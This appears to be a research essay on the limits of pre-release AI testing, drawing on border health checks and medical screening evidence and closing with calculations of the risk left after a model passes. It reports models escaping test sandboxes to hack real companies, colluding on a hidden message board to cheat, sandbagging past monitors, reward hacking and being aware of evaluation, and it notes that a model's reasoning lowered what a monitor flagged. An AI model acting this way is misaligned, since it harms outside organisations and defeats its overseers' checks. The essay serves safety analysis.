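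In 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. The company said it did not trust the results to represent real behaviour, because the model often recognised the extreme scenarios as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

For its newer Mythos 5.2, Anthropic published a measure that tries to connect awareness with behaviour. An AI judge with access to signs of the model's internal activity gives each test transcript a score out of 10 for whether the model treats the situation as a test and lets this affect a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the affected choices were better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell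 in which direction to correct the results, or how far.

### Abilities that a test fails to bring out

Tests of what a model can do have their own problem, under-elicitation, which means that testers don't get the model to perform at its best. Replaying ordinary conversations won't solve this, because few users ask a model for the hardest thing it can do.

The number of attempts can make a large difference. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra some of the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises, and it solved them in 1.3% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. If every run had the same chance of success, testers who stopped after 20 would probably have seen no successes at all:

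0.987^20 ≈ 77%

Someone who made 300 attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. But some problems are much harder than others, so repeated attempts at the same problem may help less than this figure suggests.

Simple mistakes in setting up a test can also make its scores wrong. In September, OpenAI revised Astra's published scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the tests wrongly. A similar mistake in a hacking or biology test could put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

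A model might also do badly on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform on ability tests, could do so without being caught by monitors designed to detect it. Testers therefore can't assume that the monitors would flag a deliberately low score, though the finding isn't evidence that Astra underperforms without being told to.

Under-elicitation, where a test fails to draw out a model's full ability, is especially serious when developers use the result to decide how to release the model. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that scores below the High threshold because of a weak test can be released without the additional safeguards it needs.

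## Which AI risks arise outside the pre-release test?

Even a test that measured a model perfectly on release day could miss much of the danger. Harm can happen before release, while testers or the developer's staff are using the model. A model can become more dangerous after release, when users give it new tools or train it further. Some models also never reach a particular tester.

Border checks have similar gaps, as with New Zealand's infected quarantine workers and the migrants who developed tuberculosis after passing the UK's check.

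### Harm during testing

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. They had helped each other through an internal message board without OpenAI's knowledge.

Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models got into real organisations' systems, and Anthropic found a fourth in August. In every case, the model's task was to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions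 set no limits on where the model could look.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs of a real target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon the task | Treated them as part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
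| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's systems | Decided that it was in a simulation and carried on |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one unrelated company's application | Eventually recognised that the company was real and stopped |

Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The earliest incident took place in January, so Anthropic learned of it about seven months late. The two organisations Anthropic reached in July had not noticed anything either.

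At first, Anthropic blamed the set-up more than the models, which had some reason to think that everything they met was part of the exercise. In September, it judged the models more harshly in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluding that they had been reckless and had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, which it calls biased reasoning.

The harsher view rests partly on experiments in which Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from chosen points and altered the evidence. When there were clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring, because it backed off in only about 5.5% of replays from the same point in its run.

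Anthropic found no attempt by the model to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack a computer. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

Anthropic had seen no clear warning of misbehaviour this serious in its pre-release tests. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained on tasks that were impossible by design, with rewards only for accepting failure. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, which was a faint hint of the problem, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the training a mistake.

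It is hard to say how readily the models attack real targets. The first search found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but many of the runs searched probably had no working internet connection. When Anthropic simulated the situation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Those figures are probably too high for ordinary conditions, because an automated tester was trying to provoke misbehaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake.

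Other developers had similar accidents. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company, in a statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test that Irregular ran, as Willison noted in a later post. Irregular was Anthropic's testing partner too, so these are not three independent failures. A mistake involving one shared contractor can affect several developers' tests.

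Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the UK's AISI deliberately gave it internet access. The institute had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In a statement quoted by Mobile Europe, it said that such settings had been common practice in testing and do not reflect how models reach the public. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute was building live monitoring and internet access controls to block agents that misbehave.

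When testers turn off a model's safeguards to measure its abilities, they can expose outside systems to a version with less protection than any customer's version would have.

### Risks of internal use

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing before release comes too late for some dangers. A thief could steal a finished model before the public knows it exists, or employees could misuse it. An agent with goals its developers did not intend could sabotage research or copy itself to computers outside the company.

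METR argues that pre-release tests suit products such as cars and toys because the main risk is to the people who use them. It compares powerful AI with dangerous pathogens, which laboratories must secure long before anyone uses them. It recommends that companies test models for dangerous abilities before wide internal use, if not sooner, improve internal security and monitoring, and be more open about unreleased models. It still considers pre-release testing probably necessary.

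The 2026 incidents support METR's general claim that a model can harm outsiders before release. They match its specific examples less closely, because none involved a stolen model and Anthropic's models were working on tasks people had given them.

A test required only before public release would not cover an agent that a company builds for its own staff. *Meta rogue ai agent security incident*, by Bonifield, describes a Meta engineer who used such an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted a reply without being told to, and its advice was wrong. As a result, employees had unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta said that nobody mishandled user data.

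### Changes after release

After release, the model itself, its tools and its users can all change.

Anthropic's follow-up experiments give an idea of how much training can change a result. The company tested eight of its production models in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none carried out the attack. It also tested a variant of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to be more willing to engage in reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score. This variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs (margin of error about 26% to 52%). Few customers would train a model this way on purpose, but someone who used badly designed training tasks might get some of the same effect by accident.

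New tools can add danger even if the model stays the same. A chatbot that gives bad advice about a database is less dangerous than one that can delete the records. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework requires it to revise its risk reports if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk. For its most capable models, it must also consider at least every six months whether a report needs updating. But OpenAI can only respond to changes it knows about, and a customer who connects a model to an internal payment system may not tell the company.

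Most models don't keep training while people use them, but agents can save notes and read them later, so one task can affect the next. The message board in the OpenAI incident let models build on one another's work in this way. A test that starts every run with an empty memory can't show what an agent will do after months of saved notes. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, warns that personal agents connected through email and shared documents would have the ingredients of a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself between machines.

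A model can also reach new kinds of users. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards, only to approved partners, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. To see why that restriction matters, suppose that some model gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts. Among a thousand vetted users, perhaps nobody will ask for it. If the developer then opens the model to 100 million people and one in a million wants to do harm, 100 people will ask. With 50 independent attempts each, the share who succeed is:

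1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

About 39 people would then get dangerous help from a model that may have caused no trouble among its first users. The numbers are invented, and real attempts would not be fully independent.

### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

When a developer runs a model on its own computers, it can add a filter, ban a user or switch the model off. Anthropic was able to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June because customers did not have their own copies.

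The developer of a downloadable model publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can copy them and run the model on their own machines. If someone later discovers a danger, the developer can take down the original file, but it can't delete the copies or see how people use them. Filters on the developer's computers don't apply to these copies, and people can train the copies to stop refusing harmful requests. Before publishing a model, a developer therefore needs to test what others could turn it into, as well as the version it plans to publish.

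The malicious package that Mythos 5 published is a small example of the same problem. The repository removed it in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it.

METR points out that someone could steal the weights of a private model. Withdrawing a model from the public stops outside users from misusing it but doesn't prevent theft, and a stolen model would be as hard to recall as a published one.

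### Models that a tester never sees

Even a good tester can't assess a model that its developer doesn't submit. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's work with British and American government testers as voluntary.

The public often can't tell which models a government has tested. The minister Kanishka Narayan answered a January 2026 parliamentary question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had done. He said the government does not give a running commentary on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

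In April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that comparable American organisations did get access and that Anthropic gave no public explanation.

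On 22 September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

The Trump administration reversed the request in October, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

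AISI could still have tested the models after release, but it would have lost the chance to influence them beforehand. Its earlier tests had led Anthropic to change its defences, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Some developers may not join any scheme, and the US framework excludes open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If he is right, holding back a dangerous American model may give defenders some months to prepare, but a developer outside the scheme could soon release a similar one.

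In a letter published in August, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure rules. On 9 October, President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Such reports could help outsiders count accidents like those of 2026, but the reporting requirement doesn't oblige anyone to submit a model for testing.

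### Moving the gate earlier

Developers can respond to METR's argument by adding checks earlier in a model's development. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, a model must pass a review before staff can use it and another before its release. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a safety case, which is a full argument about risk backed by evidence.

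A 35-second stop would have been fast enough for the Anthropic incidents, which lasted at least ten hours, but only if someone had noticed them first. Earlier gates also require earlier tests, so developers need secure test environments before testing begins.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. Unlike an infected traveller in quarantine, an unused model does not become less dangerous with time, so the benefit depends on what testers do in those two weeks. They could do far more than Apollo Research did in its three days with Astra.

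Neither company has shown how much risk its new gates remove. OpenAI reports in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it has brought in outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their work may eventually provide some evidence.

The most direct evidence so far on earlier safeguards comes from Anthropic, which ran its monitors on the records of its three main incidents. New live monitors that can block a model's actions caught the behaviour reliably. But Anthropic introduced them after discovering these incidents, so this result is weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of misbehaviour. Another monitor, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when that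 reasoning was removed.

Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). That estimate covers only the training delay, not the 14-day wait.

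## Does passing a check make people less careful?

Infected travellers who are missed by an entry check would have entered the country without it, but the check does harm if people who pass, or those around them, become less careful than they would otherwise have been. False reassurance means that passing a check leads people to take less care than the remaining risk warrants. If a check catches very few cases, even a small loss of caution could outweigh its benefit.

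Most of the evidence comes from medicine. It suggests that a good test result makes little difference to how carefully people behave. The clearest harm came from wrong results that also exempted people from a rule.

### Who might relax?

People who talk about false reassurance may mean quite different things, and each would need its own kind of evidence.

| Who relaxes | At the border | With an AI model | Evidence needed |
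|---|---|---|---|
| The one who passes | An infected traveller ignores a cough | No close counterpart | Offer the check to people at random, then compare their later behaviour |
| Others nearby | Relatives take no precautions with a traveller who has passed | Users stop checking the model's work | Tell some people about the result at random, then compare what they do |
| The authority | A health ministry cuts contact tracing | A developer or regulator drops a safeguard | Records of why it cut the defence, or a comparison with similar authorities that had no check |

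Nearly all the research is about the person who passes the check. These studies are useful for AI mainly because they show how people interpret a good result, since a model doesn't become less careful after passing a test.

Nobody appears to have studied whether travellers become less careful after a border check clears them. The closest evidence comes from cancer screening and from tests for Covid-19 and HIV.

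### After a clear cancer screening

Researchers in Norway invited 6,961 randomly chosen people aged 50 to 55 to have their lower bowel examined with a camera. Another 7,000 people received no invitation. About half of each group filled in questionnaires about their habits at the start and again three years later (Larsen, Grotmol and colleagues, 2007, *Impact of colorectal cancer screening on future lifestyle*).

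Most habits improved in both groups, but less in the invited group. On average, its members gained 0.24 kg more than the other group and increased their daily fruit and vegetables by a tenth of a serving less. Among people who had the examination, those with a clear result gained 0.5 kg more than those with an abnormal growth. Larsen and colleagues think this may be a modest "health certificate effect".

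The trial's later results fit that explanation less well. After 11 years, the invited group had improved 0.05 points less than the control group on a lifestyle score from 0 to 4. But by then the people with a clear result had improved more than those with a growth, the opposite of what a health certificate effect would produce. Perhaps a worrying result frightens people into better habits for only a few years. People with and without a growth may also have differed in other ways, because they were not randomly assigned to those groups.

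Cooper, Harvie and French (2017), in *Do negative screening test results cause false reassurance?*, reviewed nine trials that compared people who had passed a screening test with people who had not been screened. The trials reported 55 measures of worry, perceived risk, health and habits. Most differences between the groups were small, and few were statistically significant. Cooper and colleagues concluded that false reassurance should not count as a significant harm of screening, although they found a high risk of bias in the trials and poor measures of behaviour.

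Diet and exercise may be the wrong things to measure, since it would be much more dangerous for someone to ignore a symptom because a recent test was clear. Petticrew, Sowden and Lister-Sharp looked for evidence of this in *False-negative results in screening programs* (2001), an article based on their longer 2000 review. They found many assertions but few measurements. In one study, a clear mammogram had delayed biopsies for some women with breast cancers that could be felt as a lump, and their cancer was more likely to have reached the lymph nodes. But a British study found that missed cancers made no difference to the outlook for patients.

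Both studies looked back at old records, and Petticrew and colleagues warn that the lack of consistent evidence may only reflect how little research there is. If passing a check has a similar effect in AI, a developer might dismiss an early report of misbehaviour because the model had passed its tests.

### After a negative Covid-19 or HIV test

In the winter of 2020–21, a pilot in England allowed some people who had been near a Covid-19 case to test themselves at home every day instead of isolating. A negative result let them go out for the next 24 hours. Martin, Denford and colleagues (2021), in *Engagement with daily testing instead of self-isolating in contacts of confirmed cases*, surveyed the participants. After a negative test, 13% said they had increased their contacts, while 58% said they had fewer risky contacts.

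Interviews for a companion study with the same main title, *Engagement With Daily Testing Instead of Self-Isolating in Contacts of Confirmed Cases*, help explain this. Participants did not regard a negative result as conclusive, and many kept their distance from others. But they knew they had recently been near an infected person, and a traveller who feels well and walks past a thermal scanner may have no such reason to be careful.

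A stronger kind of study of HIV testing is Gong (2015), *HIV Testing and Risky Sexual Behaviour*, which used data from two places in East Africa where researchers had offered HIV tests at random. Gong counted the sexually transmitted infections people caught during the six-month study instead of relying on what they said about their sex lives. People who were surprised to learn that they did not have HIV took fewer risks afterwards. The working-paper version, *HIV Testing and Risky Sexual Behavior*, reports that they were 84% less likely to catch a sexually transmitted infection, while people surprised by a positive result were over nine times more likely to catch one.

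So the good news made people more careful, perhaps because they felt they had something to protect. Gong found these changes only when the result was unexpected. Most travellers expect to pass a health check, and most users probably expect a released model to be reasonably safe. A pass gives them little new information, so it may not make them much more or less careful.

### The case against worrying

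The strongest critics of the idea are Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020), in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* Risk compensation is the theory that people who feel safer take more risks, in some versions until they are back at their usual level of risk. Early in the pandemic, the World Health Organization warned that masks might lead people to neglect hand washing in this way.

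Mantzari and colleagues accept that some individuals behave like this. A cyclist may put on a helmet in order to ride faster. They argue that health officials should ask whether the average outcome gets worse across a population, and that the evidence shows no sign of it:

- Reviews of cycling and skiing helmets found little or no link with riskier behaviour.
- A review of 20 studies found that vaccination against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer, did not lead to riskier sex. Vaccinated people were less likely to have unprotected sex.
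- The few studies of circumcision to prevent HIV gave little sign of riskier behaviour afterwards.
- In trials of drugs that prevent HIV, people who took them did not have significantly more syphilis, gonorrhoea or chlamydia.
- Six randomised trials of masks covered 2,042 households, student residences and pilgrims' tents. Masks did not reduce hand washing in any of them, and in two the mask groups reported more of it.

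They also point out that observational studies report risk compensation more often than randomised trials do. For example, a review of observational studies found it among people taking the HIV drugs, but a later review of trials did not. They think the theory itself has become a danger to public health, because opponents of useful measures can use it to delay them.

Some of this evidence is weaker because it comes from trials with a placebo, where participants usually don't know whether they have the real drug. If feeling protected makes people careless, it should make both groups equally careless, and comparing them won't show the effect. Some of the HIV drug trials used a placebo, which could explain part of the gap between the two reviews. In two of those trials, the drug groups had 14% more bacterial infections of all kinds, but the true difference could be anywhere from 3% fewer to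 34% more.

The mask trials also weren't designed to study risk compensation. Three of the six gave people soap or hand sanitiser along with their masks, which could have hidden a fall in hand washing. None of the six measured whether people with masks stood closer to others.

Mantzari and colleagues are right that the claim of widespread harm has little support. Their argument works best for measures that give a lot of protection, such as a good helmet, which would still prevent injuries overall if its owner rode slightly faster. With a thermal scan that misses nine infected people in ten, a loss of caution could more easily outweigh the benefit. All their examples are also protective measures, whereas a health check doesn't protect the person who passes it.

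### How selection and self-report mislead

People often choose to take a test because their lives are changing, and this can make the test seem to cause the change. With invented numbers, suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 are about to take more sexual risks, whatever happens. Half of them get an HIV test first, as do 80 of the other 800. A researcher who follows everyone up will find this:

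Tested: 100 / 180 ≈ 56% take more risks

Untested: 100 / 820 ≈ 12% take more risks

Testing seems to make people more than four times as likely to take risks, although it had no effect on anyone.

Something like this may explain the results of *The correlates of HIV testing and impacts on sexual behavior*, a study of young people in Kenya. Women who had never been pregnant took more risks in the six months after an HIV test, while those who had been pregnant had less unprotected sex after theirs. Pregnant women often have the test as part of routine care, whereas women who had never been pregnant were more likely to have sought it because they were worried. *Repeat HIV-testing is associated with an increase in behavioral risk* followed men who have sex with men and found that risk rose with repeated tests, but could not establish that the tests were the cause.

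Selection bias can also hide carelessness, because careful people may be more willing to take tests and answer surveys. Only about 36% of the daily testers whom Martin and colleagues approached gave usable answers, and the people who didn't respond may have been the ones who broke the rules.

People usually report being more careful than they are, particularly when a health agency is asking. *Knowledge, Attitudes, and Behavior Related to COVID-19 Testing*, a review of research on Covid-19 tests, found that several studies reported high rates of self-isolation or of intending to isolate. Studies that had people record their behaviour daily were more likely to find low rates. Self-report can also make it seem that a test has made people careless when it hasn't, if people without a test exaggerate their good habits more than people with one.

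Gong's study used random assignment, which guards against selection bias, and a laboratory measure, which avoids relying on self-report. The Norwegian trial also used random assignment but relied on self-report, and its differences were so small that a slight change in how people filled in a form could have produced them.

### When a pass lifts a restriction

In September and October 2021, a private laboratory in Wolverhampton wrongly told tens of thousands of people in England that they did not have Covid-19, because staff had set the wrong threshold for a positive result. *Epidemiological impact of a large number of false negative SARS-CoV-2 test results* (Hounsome, Herr and colleagues, 2024) puts the number at about 39,000 and estimates that each wrong result led to around 1.5 further infections. *Measuring the Epidemiological Impact of a False Negative* (Fetzer) compares the 13 worst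 affected areas with similar areas elsewhere and estimates between 0.6 and 1.6 further infections per wrong result.

These effects are much larger than a quarter of a kilogram, but they don't measure false reassurance alone, because they compare a wrong negative with the positive result the person should have had. People with a positive PCR test had a duty to isolate, so a wrong negative released infected people from that duty, however careful they felt. Some of them had already tested positive at home and took the PCR test to confirm it. Many of these people might have stayed at home without the PCR test, so in their case a wrong negative was probably worse than no PCR test.

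*Sense and sensitivity*, an article on the ethics of inaccurate tests, argues that a negative result is more likely to lead to the spread of disease when it frees people from restrictions that still apply to everyone else. It therefore opposes using insensitive tests to grant exemptions. The Wolverhampton case supports the argument, although nobody has separated the effect of the rule from the effect of feeling safe.

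The laboratory itself had also been checked. According to the UK government's *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation*, the national testing programme quickly designed a process for assessing laboratories before they began work, but never planned to move them on to the standard accreditation system. The programme's staff then took too long to find the cause of the contradictory results. A local volunteer group had suggested by mid-September that faulty tests might explain a sudden fall in cases, but the laboratory went on testing until 12 October.

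The investigators, who worked for the agency that had taken over the programme, blamed weak oversight and poorly organised reviews. They did not test whether the first check had made anyone less watchful.

Authorities sometimes relax a defence openly, as Iceland did when it let travellers take a single test instead of quarantining. If the British estimates by Clifford and colleagues applied to Iceland, the change removed more than half of its protection, though that may have been reasonable while few visitors were infected.

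A check can also weaken other defences by taking up staff time, even if it reassures nobody. In California, health staff spent hours on screened travellers' records, and nobody recorded what they would otherwise have done with that time.

### Other people's caution

There is little evidence on how people behave around someone who has passed a check. *Perception of COVID-19 Testing in the Entire Population* surveyed people about what they did after a round of mass testing. Most (77.6%) said they went home, 15.7% met people from outside their household who they knew had tested negative, and 6.6% met people without knowing their results. Some may have agreed to meet because of the negative tests, but the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have met anyway.

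Mantzari and colleagues found three observational studies of how people react to someone wearing a mask, and in all three people moved further away. People could react quite differently to a traveller who has passed a check, because a mask may remind them that there is a risk, while a passed check suggests that there isn't one.

How officials describe a result also affects what people believe. In *‘Immunity Passports’ for SARS-CoV-2*, Waller, Rubin and colleagues (2020) asked 1,204 British adults to imagine that a test had found Covid-19 antibodies in their blood. Each person read one of six descriptions, chosen at random. Among those whose description used the word "immunity", 19.1% thought they had no risk of catching the virus in future, compared with 9.8% of those whose description used "antibody". Calling the result a "passport", a "certificate" or a "test" made no significant difference.

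The effect on behaviour is less clear. People who thought they had no risk were more likely to say they would wash their hands less, but the wording had no significant effect on intended hand washing or physical contact. Some who said they had no risk may not have meant it literally, since half of them put their chance of infection at 12.5% or more when asked for a number.

Waller and colleagues cite earlier evidence that stating the remaining risk in words and numbers makes people less likely to read "low risk" as "no risk". But Petticrew and colleagues warn that emphasising the limits of a screening test may discourage people from being screened.

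### What this means for AI

None of these studies involved AI. Whether a passed pre-release evaluation makes users or developers less careful is still an open question.

Anthropic's decision to release the version of Mythos 5 that had not been trained to accept failure is close to a real example of a developer dropping a safeguard because a test found no problem. The alignment tests were not the reason for the choice, though a clearly worse score might have prevented it. One case can't show how often this happens.

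OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a closer parallel to the Wolverhampton error. A model that wrongly scores below the High threshold can be released without the extra safeguards, even if everyone at the company is as careful as before. The harm comes from what the rule allows after a pass, so developers could reduce it by keeping some safeguards in place whatever the score.

Warnings against reading too much into test results are easier to find than evidence that anyone has done so. Apollo Research said that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence of alignment. Similar messages about remaining risk help patients, but Apollo's statement does not show that anyone had been falsely reassured.

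An experiment like the one by Waller and colleagues could test this with users. Researchers could give everyone the same model and randomly divide them into three groups. One group would be told that the model had passed a government safety test. Another would be told that testers had found no serious failures in 100,000 replies, which still allows a failure rate of about 3 in 100,000. The third would be told nothing. Researchers could then plant mistakes in the model's work and count how many each group caught, which would show what people do as well as what they believe.

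There are too few leading developers to run a similar experiment on them. Instead, they could publish each model's test results and the safeguards and monitoring it received after release. Outsiders could then see whether models with better scores received less monitoring, although that might be sensible if those models really were safer.

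## How much risk remains after a model passes?

A pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous, by an amount that depends on how good the test is and how common dangerous models are. Nobody knows either of these for AI, so the inputs below are illustrative and the results don't describe any real model.

### One test

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test detects half of the dangerous ones and passes 90% of the harmless ones. The test stops 50 dangerous models and 90 harmless ones. The other 860 pass, and 50 of them (about 5.8%) are dangerous.

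The general formula is the one that gave the infected share of travellers let through at the two imaginary airports. With prevalence *p* = 10%, sensitivity *s* = 50% and specificity *c* = 90%:

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*] = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.81) ≈ 5.8%

The risk that remains after a model passes is the chance that a model is dangerous and passes, divided by the overall chance that a model passes.

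The test catches half of the dangerous models, so half as many reach the public, provided the developer abandons the models that fail. The chance that a passing model is dangerous falls by less than half, from 10% to 5.8%, because the test also removes some harmless models.

The risk that remains after a pass depends heavily on the risk before the test. A pass multiplies the odds that a model is dangerous by (1 − *s*)/*c*, which is 0.56 here, whatever the odds were before. If half of all models were dangerous, a pass would lower the risk from 50% to 36%. If one in 100 were dangerous, it would lower the risk from 1% to 0.56%. Two people who agree on how good a test is can therefore still disagree about whether to release a model that passed it.

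### A second test

Suppose a government now tests the 860 models that passed, using a second test with the same sensitivity and specificity as the first. The benefit depends on whether the two tests fail for the same reasons.

| | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One test | 50 | 810 | 5.8% |
| Two tests, unrelated errors | 25 | 729 | 3.3% |
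| Two tests, same misses and same false alarms | 50 | 810 | 5.8% |
| Two tests, same misses but unrelated false alarms | 50 | 729 | 6.4% |

If the errors are unrelated, the second test catches half of the dangerous models that the first one missed, and the risk falls to 3.3%. If both tests miss the same models and raise the same false alarms, the second adds nothing. In the bottom row, the second test removes 81 harmless models and no dangerous ones, so each model that passes is slightly more likely to be dangerous than it was after one test.

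Different AI tests probably miss many of the same problems. A model that recognises when it is being tested may behave well in every test, whoever runs it, and this awareness affected tests of GPT-6 Astra by OpenAI, the UK's AISI and Apollo Research. OpenAI suggests treating a test in which the model reasons about how it will be graded much like one whose questions the model saw in training. A model that deliberately underperforms on one ability test would also do so on others. Transformer quotes someone who works on monitoring at OpenAI as "very worried" that Astra deliberately underperforms on some safety-related tasks, though this is not a measurement.

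OpenAI tested Astra on the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises, adding an easier target that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. In AISI's simulated hacking exercise, however, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted area in some runs, so OpenAI's result alone could have given the false impression that the fault was gone. OpenAI says its result is limited evidence about other tasks.

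A second test is worth most when it works differently from the first, as a laboratory test does from a thermometer.

### The floor that better tests can't lower

Some dangerous models may show no sign of danger during any test, like infected travellers who are still incubating a disease. Suppose that this is true of 30 of the 100 dangerous models, perhaps because the danger depends on tools that users will connect later. A perfect test would catch the other 70 and raise no false alarms. The risk after a pass would still be:

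30 / (30 + 900) ≈ 3.2%

Ordinary tests don't get even that low. Suppose each test catches 50 of the 70 detectable models, for the same overall sensitivity of 50% as before, and that errors on the detectable models are unrelated. The risk is 5.8% after one test, 4.7% after two and 4.6% after three. It rises to 4.9% after a fourth, because almost all the detectable models have already been caught and the test keeps stopping harmless ones. To get below the floor, a developer has to change the test conditions so that the hidden dangers show, for instance by giving the model the tools users are likely to give it.

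### How much lost caution cancels the benefit?

A dangerous model does more harm if more people use it, if it has access to more systems or if it has fewer safeguards. Call all of this its exposure, *E*, and suppose that a pass multiplies it by a factor *b*. Leaving aside constants, the expected harm is:

Without the gate: *p* × *E*

With the gate: *p*(1 − *s*) × *bE*

The gate does net harm when the second figure is larger than the first, which happens when *b* is greater than 1/(1 − *s*).

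| Sensitivity | Increase in exposure that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times |
| 30% | 1.43 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

If a test catches 30% of dangerous models, pre-release screening does more harm than good when a pass raises exposure by more than 43%. This break-even point doesn't depend on how common dangerous models are or on the test's specificity, although the calculation leaves out the problems that false alarms cause.

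A 43% increase would be far larger than most changes in behaviour that researchers have found after a good medical test result. A rule that removes a safeguard could easily have an effect that large. Suppose that filters block 90% of dangerous requests, and that a developer withholds every model that fails its test but drops the filters from every model that passes. Ten times as many dangerous requests would then reach a dangerous model that passes, so the test must catch more than 90% of dangerous models for this rule to do better than putting filters on every model.

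Many developers would instead release the failing models with filters and the passing ones without. This can never be safer than putting filters on every model, however good the test is, but it lets developers release harmless models without the expense and annoyance of filters. It is still an improvement on releasing every model without filters. So the size of *b* depends on what the developer would have done without the test.

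### Where the comparison with a border fails

The formulas work equally well for travellers and models, but the two gates differ in ways that change how much each is worth.

Testers can spend weeks on one model, whereas airport staff have only seconds for each passenger. Because testers have time to investigate every alarm, they can make the test very sensitive and accept more false alarms than an airport could handle. This makes pre-release testing more valuable than airport screening, at least where testers get longer than the three days that Apollo Research had with Astra.

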